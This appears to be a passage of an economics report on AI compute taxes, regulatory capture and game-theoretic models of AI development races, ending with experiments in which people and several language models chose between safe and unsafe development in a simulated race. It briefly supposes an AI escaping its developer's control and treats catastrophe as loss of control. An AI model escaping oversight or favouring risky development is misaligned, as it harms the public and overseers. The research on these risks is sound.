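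A tax on electricity, like Virginia's, doesn't require transfer prices or a count of chip-hours because the utility already meters the power. It covers internal use as well as rentals, but it taxes the same computation more heavily on inefficient chips.

### What long contracts change

When a new tax begins in the middle of a contract, the contract's wording may matter more than the number of suppliers. The cloud company absorbs the tax if the contract fixes the total price, but the developer pays if the contract allows new taxes to be added to the bill. Unless the two sides renegotiate, the market affects the price only when the contract ends.

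For Anthropic, this could take a long time. Its agreements with Google and Microsoft run until 2033, and its agreement with Amazon until 2036. Some of its other commitments last until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX are much more flexible. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that they cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. SpaceX could therefore demand that Anthropic pay a new tax, or it could take back the chips for xAI. The data company PitchBook (2026) estimated earlier in the year that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A 20 percent tax on the SpaceX agreements would cost that much in five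 to eight months. But moving to another cloud company would not help if that company passed on the same tax.

Long contracts can also protect established developers from new rivals. If an old contract fixes the total price, the developer holding it avoids the tax until the contract ends, while a newcomer signing a new contract pays immediately. This works like grandfathering, even if the tax law contains no exemption.

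If the contract passes the tax on instead, a tax on payments may raise Anthropic's costs without reducing its use of computing. Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would owe the same tax if it left chips idle. A charge on hours used would give Anthropic a reason to leave chips idle when the work is worth less than the charge, so such a charge could reduce risky training even before the contracts end.

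### Would cloud companies absorb the tax?

Cloud companies might absorb a tax to protect the developers they have invested in. Amazon, for example, reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon also benefits from having a leading developer help design and test its chips. The FTC found that cloud companies sometimes give their partners discounts.

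But owning shares is a weak reason to absorb the whole tax. Amazon's contract with Anthropic averages $11 billion a year, so a 20 percent tax would come to $2.2 billion a year. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12 percent, so its share of Anthropic's saving would be at most $264 million. Amazon would need another reason to give up the remaining $1.9 billion, such as keeping Anthropic in business or winning its next contract. A cloud company might not lose much even if its partner failed. In another document the FTC obtained, one cloud company expected to recover its investment in equipment by reselling the capacity or using it internally.

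A shortage of chips is a better reason to expect cloud companies to bear the tax. If every chip is busy and nobody can quickly add more, the rental price depends on what renters will pay, not on what the chips cost. Suppose renters will pay at most 100 for the last available hour. A tax of 20 on every hour then leaves the price at 100, and the owner keeps 80. The integrated developer's cost still rises from 60 to 80, so the gap between its cost and the rental price falls from 40 to 20.

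Microsoft and Amazon both described shortages of AI capacity in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic still had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term computing because demand had outrun its long-term supply. But a shortage protects renters less if the tax applies only to rentals, because owners can keep more chips for their own models instead of renting them out. Under either tax, the protection also fades over time, because owners who earn less from each chip build fewer data centers, and the price rises.

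Cloud companies may also absorb the tax only for their partners. The FTC staff raise a similar concern, that a cloud company that invests in one developer might limit other developers' access to computing. In the chip-hour example, if cloud companies absorb a rental tax for Anthropic but not for a start-up, Anthropic still pays 100 per hour while the start-up pays 120, which is 60 more than Google pays.

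## Do established companies gain from AI rules and taxes?

Established companies can gain from a rule or tax that costs them money if it costs their rivals more or keeps new rivals out. This seems to have happened in the American cement industry after 1990. In AI, safety duties that cost every company about the same are more likely to help established companies than taxes that rise with a company's size. But lobbying could make such a tax favor established companies too.

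### The argument that AI rules are a moat

Critics say AI rules can become a regulatory moat that protects the leading companies from competition. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* blames regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own benefit. In its account, lawmakers want to respond to public fears about AI but lack expertise, so they turn to the leading developers for help. The resulting rules may be well meant, but they also keep rivals out.

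George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek out regulation and that it mainly serves their interests, partly by controlling who can enter. Suppose a rule would raise the profits of three companies by $500 million each and cost 100 million customers $20 each. Customers would lose $2 billion in total, more than the $1.5 billion the companies would gain. But each company could justify spending millions on lobbying, while few customers would write a letter over $20, and start-ups that don't exist yet couldn't lobby at all.

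Genuine moral concerns can make such rules easier to pass. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", a name that refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops had to close. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, comparing people who warn of catastrophe to the Baptists and some AI company leaders to the bootleggers.

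Critics who say AI rules protect established companies from competition make their strongest case when they assume those companies are sincere. A developer that sincerely fears AI will probably recommend the safety practices it already follows. If those practices become law, the developer pays little extra, while its rivals have to develop them from scratch.

### When a company gains from a cost it also pays

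Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes how a company can profit from a change that raises its own costs, as long as the price it can charge rises by more. Unlike cutting prices to drive out rivals, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money first.

Suppose three companies compete as in the Cournot model. The price is 100 − Q, each unit costs 20 to produce, and each company has fixed costs of 300. Each sells 20 units at a price of 40 and makes a profit of 100. The table shows how different rules would change these results.

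| Added cost | Companies | Price | Incumbent's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 per unit for everyone | 3 | 41.50 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 per unit for the incumbent, 3 for rivals | 3 | 42 | 100 | 61 |
| 2 per unit for the incumbent, 5 for rivals | 3 | 43 | 141 | 24 |
| Fixed cost of 80 for everyone | 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed cost of 150 for everyone | 2 | 46.67 | 261 | 261 |

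When rivals pay 5 more per unit, the incumbent pays an extra 2 on each of its 21 units, or 42 in total, yet its profit rises by 41. With three companies, the incumbent gains if its rivals' unit costs rise by more than one and a half times as much as its own. With two companies, the rival's increase has to be more than twice as large as the incumbent's. With ten, an increase about 11 percent larger than the incumbent's is enough, because the higher costs of nine rivals push up the price.

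A fixed cost, by contrast, doesn't affect the price until a company leaves the market. If the cost is 80, all three companies stay and each one's profit falls by 80. If it is 150, one company leaves and the other two are better off than before, as in the earlier example of a $20 million tax. An incumbent therefore has a reason to oppose a small fixed cost and to welcome a large one if it is confident that a rival will leave instead.

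### Cement after the 1990 clean air rules

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) provides the best evidence that established companies can gain from a costly rule. Ryan studied American makers of Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete. Cement is expensive to transport, so plants compete in regional markets, each typically with about four companies.

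The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required all major polluters to get operating permits. New plants also had to pass environmental testing and certification, which industry sources expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. Regulators took 12 years to finish the new emission limits, so at first the amendments had little effect on the cost of producing cement.

Ryan couldn't observe the full cost of entry, so he used two decades of data to work out when companies built, expanded or closed plants, and then calculated what costs would make those decisions profitable. He estimates that the average cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from $183 million to $223 million, while other costs didn't clearly change. Companies opened 15 plants in the years before the amendments and four in the years after.

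Ryan then simulated markets with the old and new entry costs. Existing companies gained from the higher costs because they faced less competition, while potential entrants and buyers lost. He estimates the overall loss at $810 million to $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. An ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have wrongly shown existing companies losing.

The rise in entry costs is several times larger than the $5 million to $10 million that the industry expected. Delays and uncertainty could explain some of the difference. But the rules applied nationwide, so Ryan had to compare the years before and after 1990, and other changes in the industry may have contributed to the rise. His estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly $2 million to $85 million.

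The cement companies gained from the costs that the rules imposed on newcomers, but they fought the costs to their own plants. Ryan notes that legal opposition from their trade association was one reason that, by 2009, no company had changed its production process in response to the amendments. An established company's gain from a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company wanted it.

A price on pollution can also cause problems in a market with few companies. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012) found that charging cement companies for the full damage from their carbon emissions could leave society worse off, partly because cement companies with market power already produce too little.

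### Websites after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), introduced in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the law took effect. In the first week afterward, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU and were more likely to drop small ones.

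The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent after the GDPR took effect, with Google and Facebook among the main beneficiaries. A rise of that size would move a Herfindahl index from 2,000 to 2,340. But Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

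Concentration among the companies that track mobile app users barely changed after the EU's privacy law, GDPR, took effect. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared 2017 with 2020 using a concentration index that runs up to 10,000. The index rose from 1,120 to 1,150 when every app counted equally, and fell from 710 to 670 when popular apps counted for more. Either the law had little lasting effect on these companies, or other changes over the three years hid it.

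The GDPR also created business for newcomers. Websites needed software to ask visitors for consent, and fewer than 20 suppliers offered it before the law. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) finds that Cookiebot and OneTrust then entered and quickly eroded the lead of an earlier supplier, Iubenda. By the end of 2023, OneTrust had 27.6 percent of the worldwide market. Google, which entered in 2020, was second with 16.1 percent.

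AI safety rules could similarly create work for new testing and auditing companies without making it easier to train a frontier model. They could also favor well-known developers indirectly. A hospital worried about breaking the rules might buy from a developer it already trusts, much as websites kept Google and dropped smaller suppliers.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

The debate over whether AI rules shield established companies from competition has recently centered on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology. In July 2026, Sacks objected to efforts to label Chinese open-weight models as stolen technology, because American start-ups build on those models. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition."

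In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of regulatory capture. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sacks replied that the companies didn't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

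Commentators on the left and right shared some of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needed to stay part of an oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating. In November, Tom's Hardware interviewed experts about how legislation might be a convenient way to control the market. Its article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), points out that American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial lead.

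In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei sets out principles for a law. He argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how carefully companies build it, and that commercial competition can push them to be careless. He wants companies to slow down but rejects a general pause, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

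He answers Sacks's September objection by arguing that voluntary restraint isn't enough, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

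Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that this was especially true of developers with a single family of models, and that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

### Would the proposals keep newcomers out?

Some of Amodei's proposals would make entry harder, while others might make it easier.

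| Proposal | What it involves | Likely effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A new assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or uses one internally | Harder, because much of the cost is fixed |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed testers, with government power to block a model | Harder, because of fixed costs and delays |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees | Harder, because of fixed costs |
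| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | Easier, because it mainly slows the leaders |
| Pacing the frontier | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Depends on how the limit works |

Sacks is right that fixed costs are a greater burden on small companies. If the first three duties together cost each developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.07 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 35 percent of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. Anthropic would pay even less because it has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

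His point about custom models depends on which models the law covers. If testing cost $1 million per model, 1,000 businesses that each adapted one model would pay $1 billion in total, while a developer with four frontier models would pay $4 million. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier models and the companies that build them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, similarly reserves its most extensive requirements for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

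A narrow law could still come to cover smaller companies. If it applied to every model above a fixed level of capability, much smaller companies would face all of its duties as the cost of training such a model fell. Raising the cutoff as the frontier advances would avoid this but exempt models that are just as dangerous as before. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

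A limit on the frontier could even make room for more developers. In the version of Sutton's model with a $100 billion market, three developers each spend $7.4 billion on quality, mostly because their rivals do. If a limit on capability held each developer's spending to $4 billion, five could cover their costs. But if the law instead limited how fast each company could improve, the leader would keep its lead, much like a company whose old models escape a new tax. (A joint slowdown could also give rivals cover to act as a cartel, which is a separate objection.)

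Amodei's response to worries about China fits the moat argument better than any other part of his plan. Stanton reports that he wants strong controls on chip exports, a block on Chinese access to overseas data centers, and a crackdown on distillation. These measures raise costs for some of Anthropic's closest followers but not for Anthropic. Security concerns may still justify them, but Anthropic would benefit commercially either way.

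### What the developers' behavior says about their motives

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed some of its AI development. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it in research to improve future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. These delays are hard to explain if Anthropic cares only about beating rivals, though a company could accept a short delay to win public trust or influence legislation.

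Amodei's theory of safety makes his motives even harder to separate. He argues that Anthropic can pull other companies toward safer practices, and that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead. If he is right, a law that protects Anthropic's position serves its safety goals as well as its profits. He might then support the same law whether he was sincere about safety or interested only in profit.

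Large developers haven't always supported rules that small companies would have found harder to follow. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The simplest version of Stigler's theory predicts more support from incumbents. OpenAI and Meta may have expected the duties to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition, as happens to the companies facing a fixed cost of 80 in the table.

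Support for regulation has since grown while cheap Chinese rivals have improved, which fits the argument that established companies back rules to keep competitors out. But AI has also become much more dangerous in that time, so the timing fits a sincere change of mind just as well.

### Taxes and compliance duties

A tax can cost small companies less than large ones. Faivre and Cen point out that a government can aim a tax mainly at large companies, and that even small companies already know how to file taxes.

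But AI companies could use the same flexibility to lobby for a narrow tax base, special credits, or reporting methods that favor them. Faivre and Cen warn that these companies are rich and technically expert, while the people who would benefit from a tax are scattered. They also cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower effective tax rates.

The table shows how one reasonable-looking exemption could reverse a tax's effect on competition. It compares a developer with $10 billion in revenue to one with $100 million.

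| Measure | Large developer pays | Small developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certification costing $10 million | $10 million (0.1% of revenue) | $10 million (10%) |
| 2 percent tax on revenue | $200 million (2%) | $2 million (2%) |
| The same tax, waived for companies that get the certification | $10 million (0.1%) | $2 million (2%) |

With the waiver, the large developer gets certified and saves $190 million. The small one is better off paying the tax, so it pays twenty times the share of revenue that its rival does. Faivre and Cen suggest tax reductions for models that do well on safety benchmarks, which could also favor large developers if the tests were expensive. The waiver might still be worthwhile if certification made large developers much safer, but they would have a reason to lobby for it either way.

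### Taxes that AI leaders have supported

The taxes that AI company leaders have publicly supported look less like barriers to entry than the safety duties do. In 2025, Amodei suggested redistributing about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model, and he acknowledged that this wasn't in his economic interest. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the tax would cost it about $2 billion a year.

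OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021. The fund would collect 2.5 percent of large companies' market value each year, payable in shares, and exempt small companies. It would also collect a tax on private land and distribute the proceeds of both taxes to citizens. According to Faivre and Cen, a recent OpenAI policy paper revived the idea.

Both proposals are meant to share AI's wealth, and neither would tax dangerous development more heavily. Amodei's and Altman's support for these taxes is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a tax on training or on risk, which could cost them more if it worked as intended.

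## Do fewer competitors take fewer risks in an AI race?

In most models of an AI race, developers take fewer risks when they have fewer competitors. But how careful the leader can be without losing its lead seems to depend more on how close its nearest rival is than on how many rivals it has. A tax that drives out a distant follower may therefore do little to slow the leaders compared with one that drives out a close rival.

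### When cutting corners pays

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that much later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

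Unlike real gamblers, teams may not mind losing. The model measures rivalry, e, from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, even itself. Let n be the number of teams, s their level of safety, and μ the highest possible skill. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. In exchange, the team's AI becomes more likely to cause a disaster by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

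se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

With more teams, each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting corners still improves its odds of winning by the same amount. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If skill counts for twice as much (μ = 2), the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60 percent with five.

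Risk also depends on what teams know about one another. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with the strongest rivalry (e = 1). Skill matters little when μ is 1 and a lot when μ is 10.

| What teams know | Skill matters little: 2 teams | 5 teams | Skill matters a lot: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
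| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams can be safer than two when each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

AI developers can test one another's released models, so the last row probably fits them best, although they can't see what their rivals keep in-house. In that case the most skilled team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team:

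leader's safety = lead/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The formula then puts the leader's safety level at 0.6. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the second team has no reason to take the extra risk. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake it.

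The number of teams doesn't appear in this formula. More teams raise the danger only because they tend to bring the top two closer together. When μ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

A tax could therefore have very different effects depending on which team it drives out. If three teams have skills of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and e is still 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a tax drives out the weakest team, which is the most likely to struggle with a flat fee, the risk stays the same. If it drives out the second team instead, the lead grows to 0.5 and the leader can choose to be completely safe.

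### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Teams in that model don't have budgets, so none of them gains resources when a rival leaves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

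A fixed pool describes a chip shortage well, because the chips one developer uses are unavailable to the others. If a tax drove out a developer during a shortage, the others could take over its chips, and the model implies that they would use a larger share for safety. A fixed pool is a less accurate description of a period when new investors bring new money and chip makers can expand.

In the model, companies also expect to gain from AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway. Suppose three equal companies are racing, with a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of them $1 trillion. If there is no disaster, the winner gains $300 billion. Each company's chance of winning is then worth $80 billion and its expected loss from disaster is $200 billion, so all three would prefer that nobody built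 AGI. But a company that drops out still expects to lose the $200 billion if the other two carry on at the same risk, so it is $80 billion better off staying in the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a separate model and finds a similar "suicide region" in which competition forces companies to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. It also finds that well-designed liability could deter them from doing so, which supports charging developers for risk directly.

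According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is below or above the critical number. With few companies, more resources can make AGI safer because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capability, as UChicago Harris (2026) explains in an account of the research. If the number of companies is already below the critical number, a tax on computing could therefore take money that would have paid for safety.

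Consolidation improves welfare in only some versions of the model. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A flat fee might achieve some of this without a subsidy. In the earlier example based on Sutton's theory, a $5 billion fee left two developers with almost four times the profit each. They could spend that profit on safety, but Sutton's theory doesn't imply that they would.

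### Why more developers race harder

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition shortens the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three developers race and 69 months under a common rule that sets the same pace for all of them.

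Each developer decides how much of its computing to use for making its AI more capable. It uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all of them hoped to earn. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Slowing down can reduce the danger because safety research has more time to prepare for each new level of capability. Each developer compares this benefit with what it loses by waiting. In the model, a racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

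Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers. The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25 percent, and κ, which measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, is 7.5 percent. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π, which is a half when there are three developers.

The first part of the formula grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three developers, each ignores two thirds of that danger. The second part grows because each extra developer is another rival to take the prize from. For three developers, the total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A common rule delays all developers equally, so nobody gains or loses a lead and the industry counts all of the danger. The industry then accepts a month of delay whenever that reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

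| Developers | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing used for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. That is most of the reduction a common rule would achieve if it could delay AI by no more than a year. Such a rule would lower the chance to 47 percent.

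These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and then chose κ so that three racing developers would use half their computing for research. The model therefore assumes an 18-month race rather than predicting one, and calculates what would happen with different numbers of developers or different rules. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the assumed race were shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ would make developers choose to use half their computing for research.

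If a head start matters half as much for winning the prize, three developers take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. This reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three developers would. Rules that made it easier for customers to switch to a later model might make a head start matter less without excluding any developer.

The model also assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so each one contributes less as others join. Gan tries another version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Its formula gives 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so losing a rival would barely slow the others down. But if one of three developers left, there would be one fewer that could cause a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 60 percent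 even if the remaining two raced just as hard. In this version too, total risk rises with each developer from one to five.

### What happens if developers publish everything

Full publication would have a larger effect than removing a competitor. If all developers immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer affect who won the prize. Each developer's research would also move everyone forward equally, so a developer that sped up would bring its own share of the danger closer by as much as everyone else's. Gan shows that developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, even though each decided alone.

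This requires developers to publish everything immediately. A developer that publishes its findings three months late still has a three-month lead, and keeping research private also brings the race back. The model leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use the published work. It also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count the danger of giving criminals better models.

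A common rule avoids these problems but raises antitrust questions, because rivals would have to accept a shared limit on research. In its guidance, the US Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition. Gan argues for distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But the model has no prices or customer demand, so it can't show that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. Under the rule, a developer would also still improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up.

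Voluntary restraint by one developer achieves much less. If one of the three nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed.

### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Competition can also affect when developers release an AI they have already built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare a market with one company to a market with two. In their model, a company can release its AI now, or test it first and then decide whether to release it. The AI may turn out to be unsafe, but a company that releases before its rival gains a larger share of the market.

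This can go wrong if, for example, releasing now costs a company $2 billion in expected accidents, but releasing before its rival moves $3 billion in future profit from the rival to the company.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $0 | −$3 billion |
| Company releases now | +$1 billion | −$2 billion |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and lose $2 billion each, although they would have been better off if both had waited, as a single company would have done.

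The temptation is stronger when the two companies' AI systems are similar. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a company that waits is more likely to face a successful rival. AI developers use many of the same methods, so their systems may be similar in this way.

But similar technology can also make companies too slow to release. If a rival's release will reveal whether both systems are safe, a company may prefer to let the rival take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that, as a result, fewer companies may release early than would maximize their joint profit. As AI becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem changes from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and eventually no company releases early, with or without competition. Companies wait for each other only if they can withdraw an unsafe AI before it does more harm. They could plausibly withdraw a faulty chatbot,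 but not a model that has escaped its developer's control.

A monopoly isn't automatically safe either. Its choice of when to release is right for society only if it bears the same share of the harm from an accident as it receives of the benefit from success. If it pays $1 of every $10 of harm but keeps $1 of every $3 of benefit, it releases too early even with no rivals. A corrective tax could fix that, but only by charging the company for the harm, because it already has no competitors.

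### When one developer's costs are lower

A tax can change the gap between developers without driving any of them out. For example, exempting old models or taxing only rented computing gives some developers lower costs than others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which one developer pays less for computing. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

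They find that a large enough cost advantage makes disaster very unlikely. The favored developer is far enough ahead to win without improving performance further, so it can spend on safety instead. Suppose two developers each have a performance of 50. If one raises its performance to 60, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 54.5 percent. But if it starts at 500 and its rival at 50, another 10 points raises its chance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

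A small advantage can make disaster more likely. The favored developer uses its cheaper computing to improve performance, which makes the AI harder to keep safe, and its rival is still close enough to compete. The favorable result also assumes that developers want a better AI only to win. If they would keep improving it even without rivals, a very large advantage might still not lead to enough spending on safety.

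The cost differences in the earlier examples were fairly small. A tax on rented computing, for instance, added 20 percent to renters' costs. An exemption of that size might make the race more dangerous without driving any developer out. But Jensen and colleagues exclude entry and exit, so their model can't show how a tax would change the number of developers.

The models differ in what they assume about that number, and so in which effects of a tax they can describe.

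| Model | Number of developers | If a developer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any | The others keep their own skill |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any, sharing a fixed pool | The others get its resources |
| Gan | One to five in the main examples | The others keep their own computing |
| Choi and colleagues | One or two | The other faces no competition |
| Jensen and colleagues | Fixed, usually two | No developer can leave |

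In all of them, the number of developers comes from outside the model. None calculates how many would stay after a tax.

### People and language models in simulated races

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs.

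In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 points, or each won 50 if they tied. But the more often a winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose everything. For a player who had always chosen it, this risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

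At the two higher risk levels, two players who raced would expect fewer points than two who developed safely. Given the payoffs, two players who always chose safe development would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61 points each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. Yet people in all three groups often chose unsafe development.

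The researchers had expected less unsafe development at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. They had also expected people who liked gambling to take more risks in the race, and that didn't happen either.

They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

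Falling behind also mattered, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it wasn't significant in an analysis that ignored players' first moves. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, being further ahead slightly raised the odds of an unsafe choice. These patterns also came from an unplanned search, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

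Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding a third. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of players and used language models instead of people. It compared how seven models played the two-player race with how people had played it in the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
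|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

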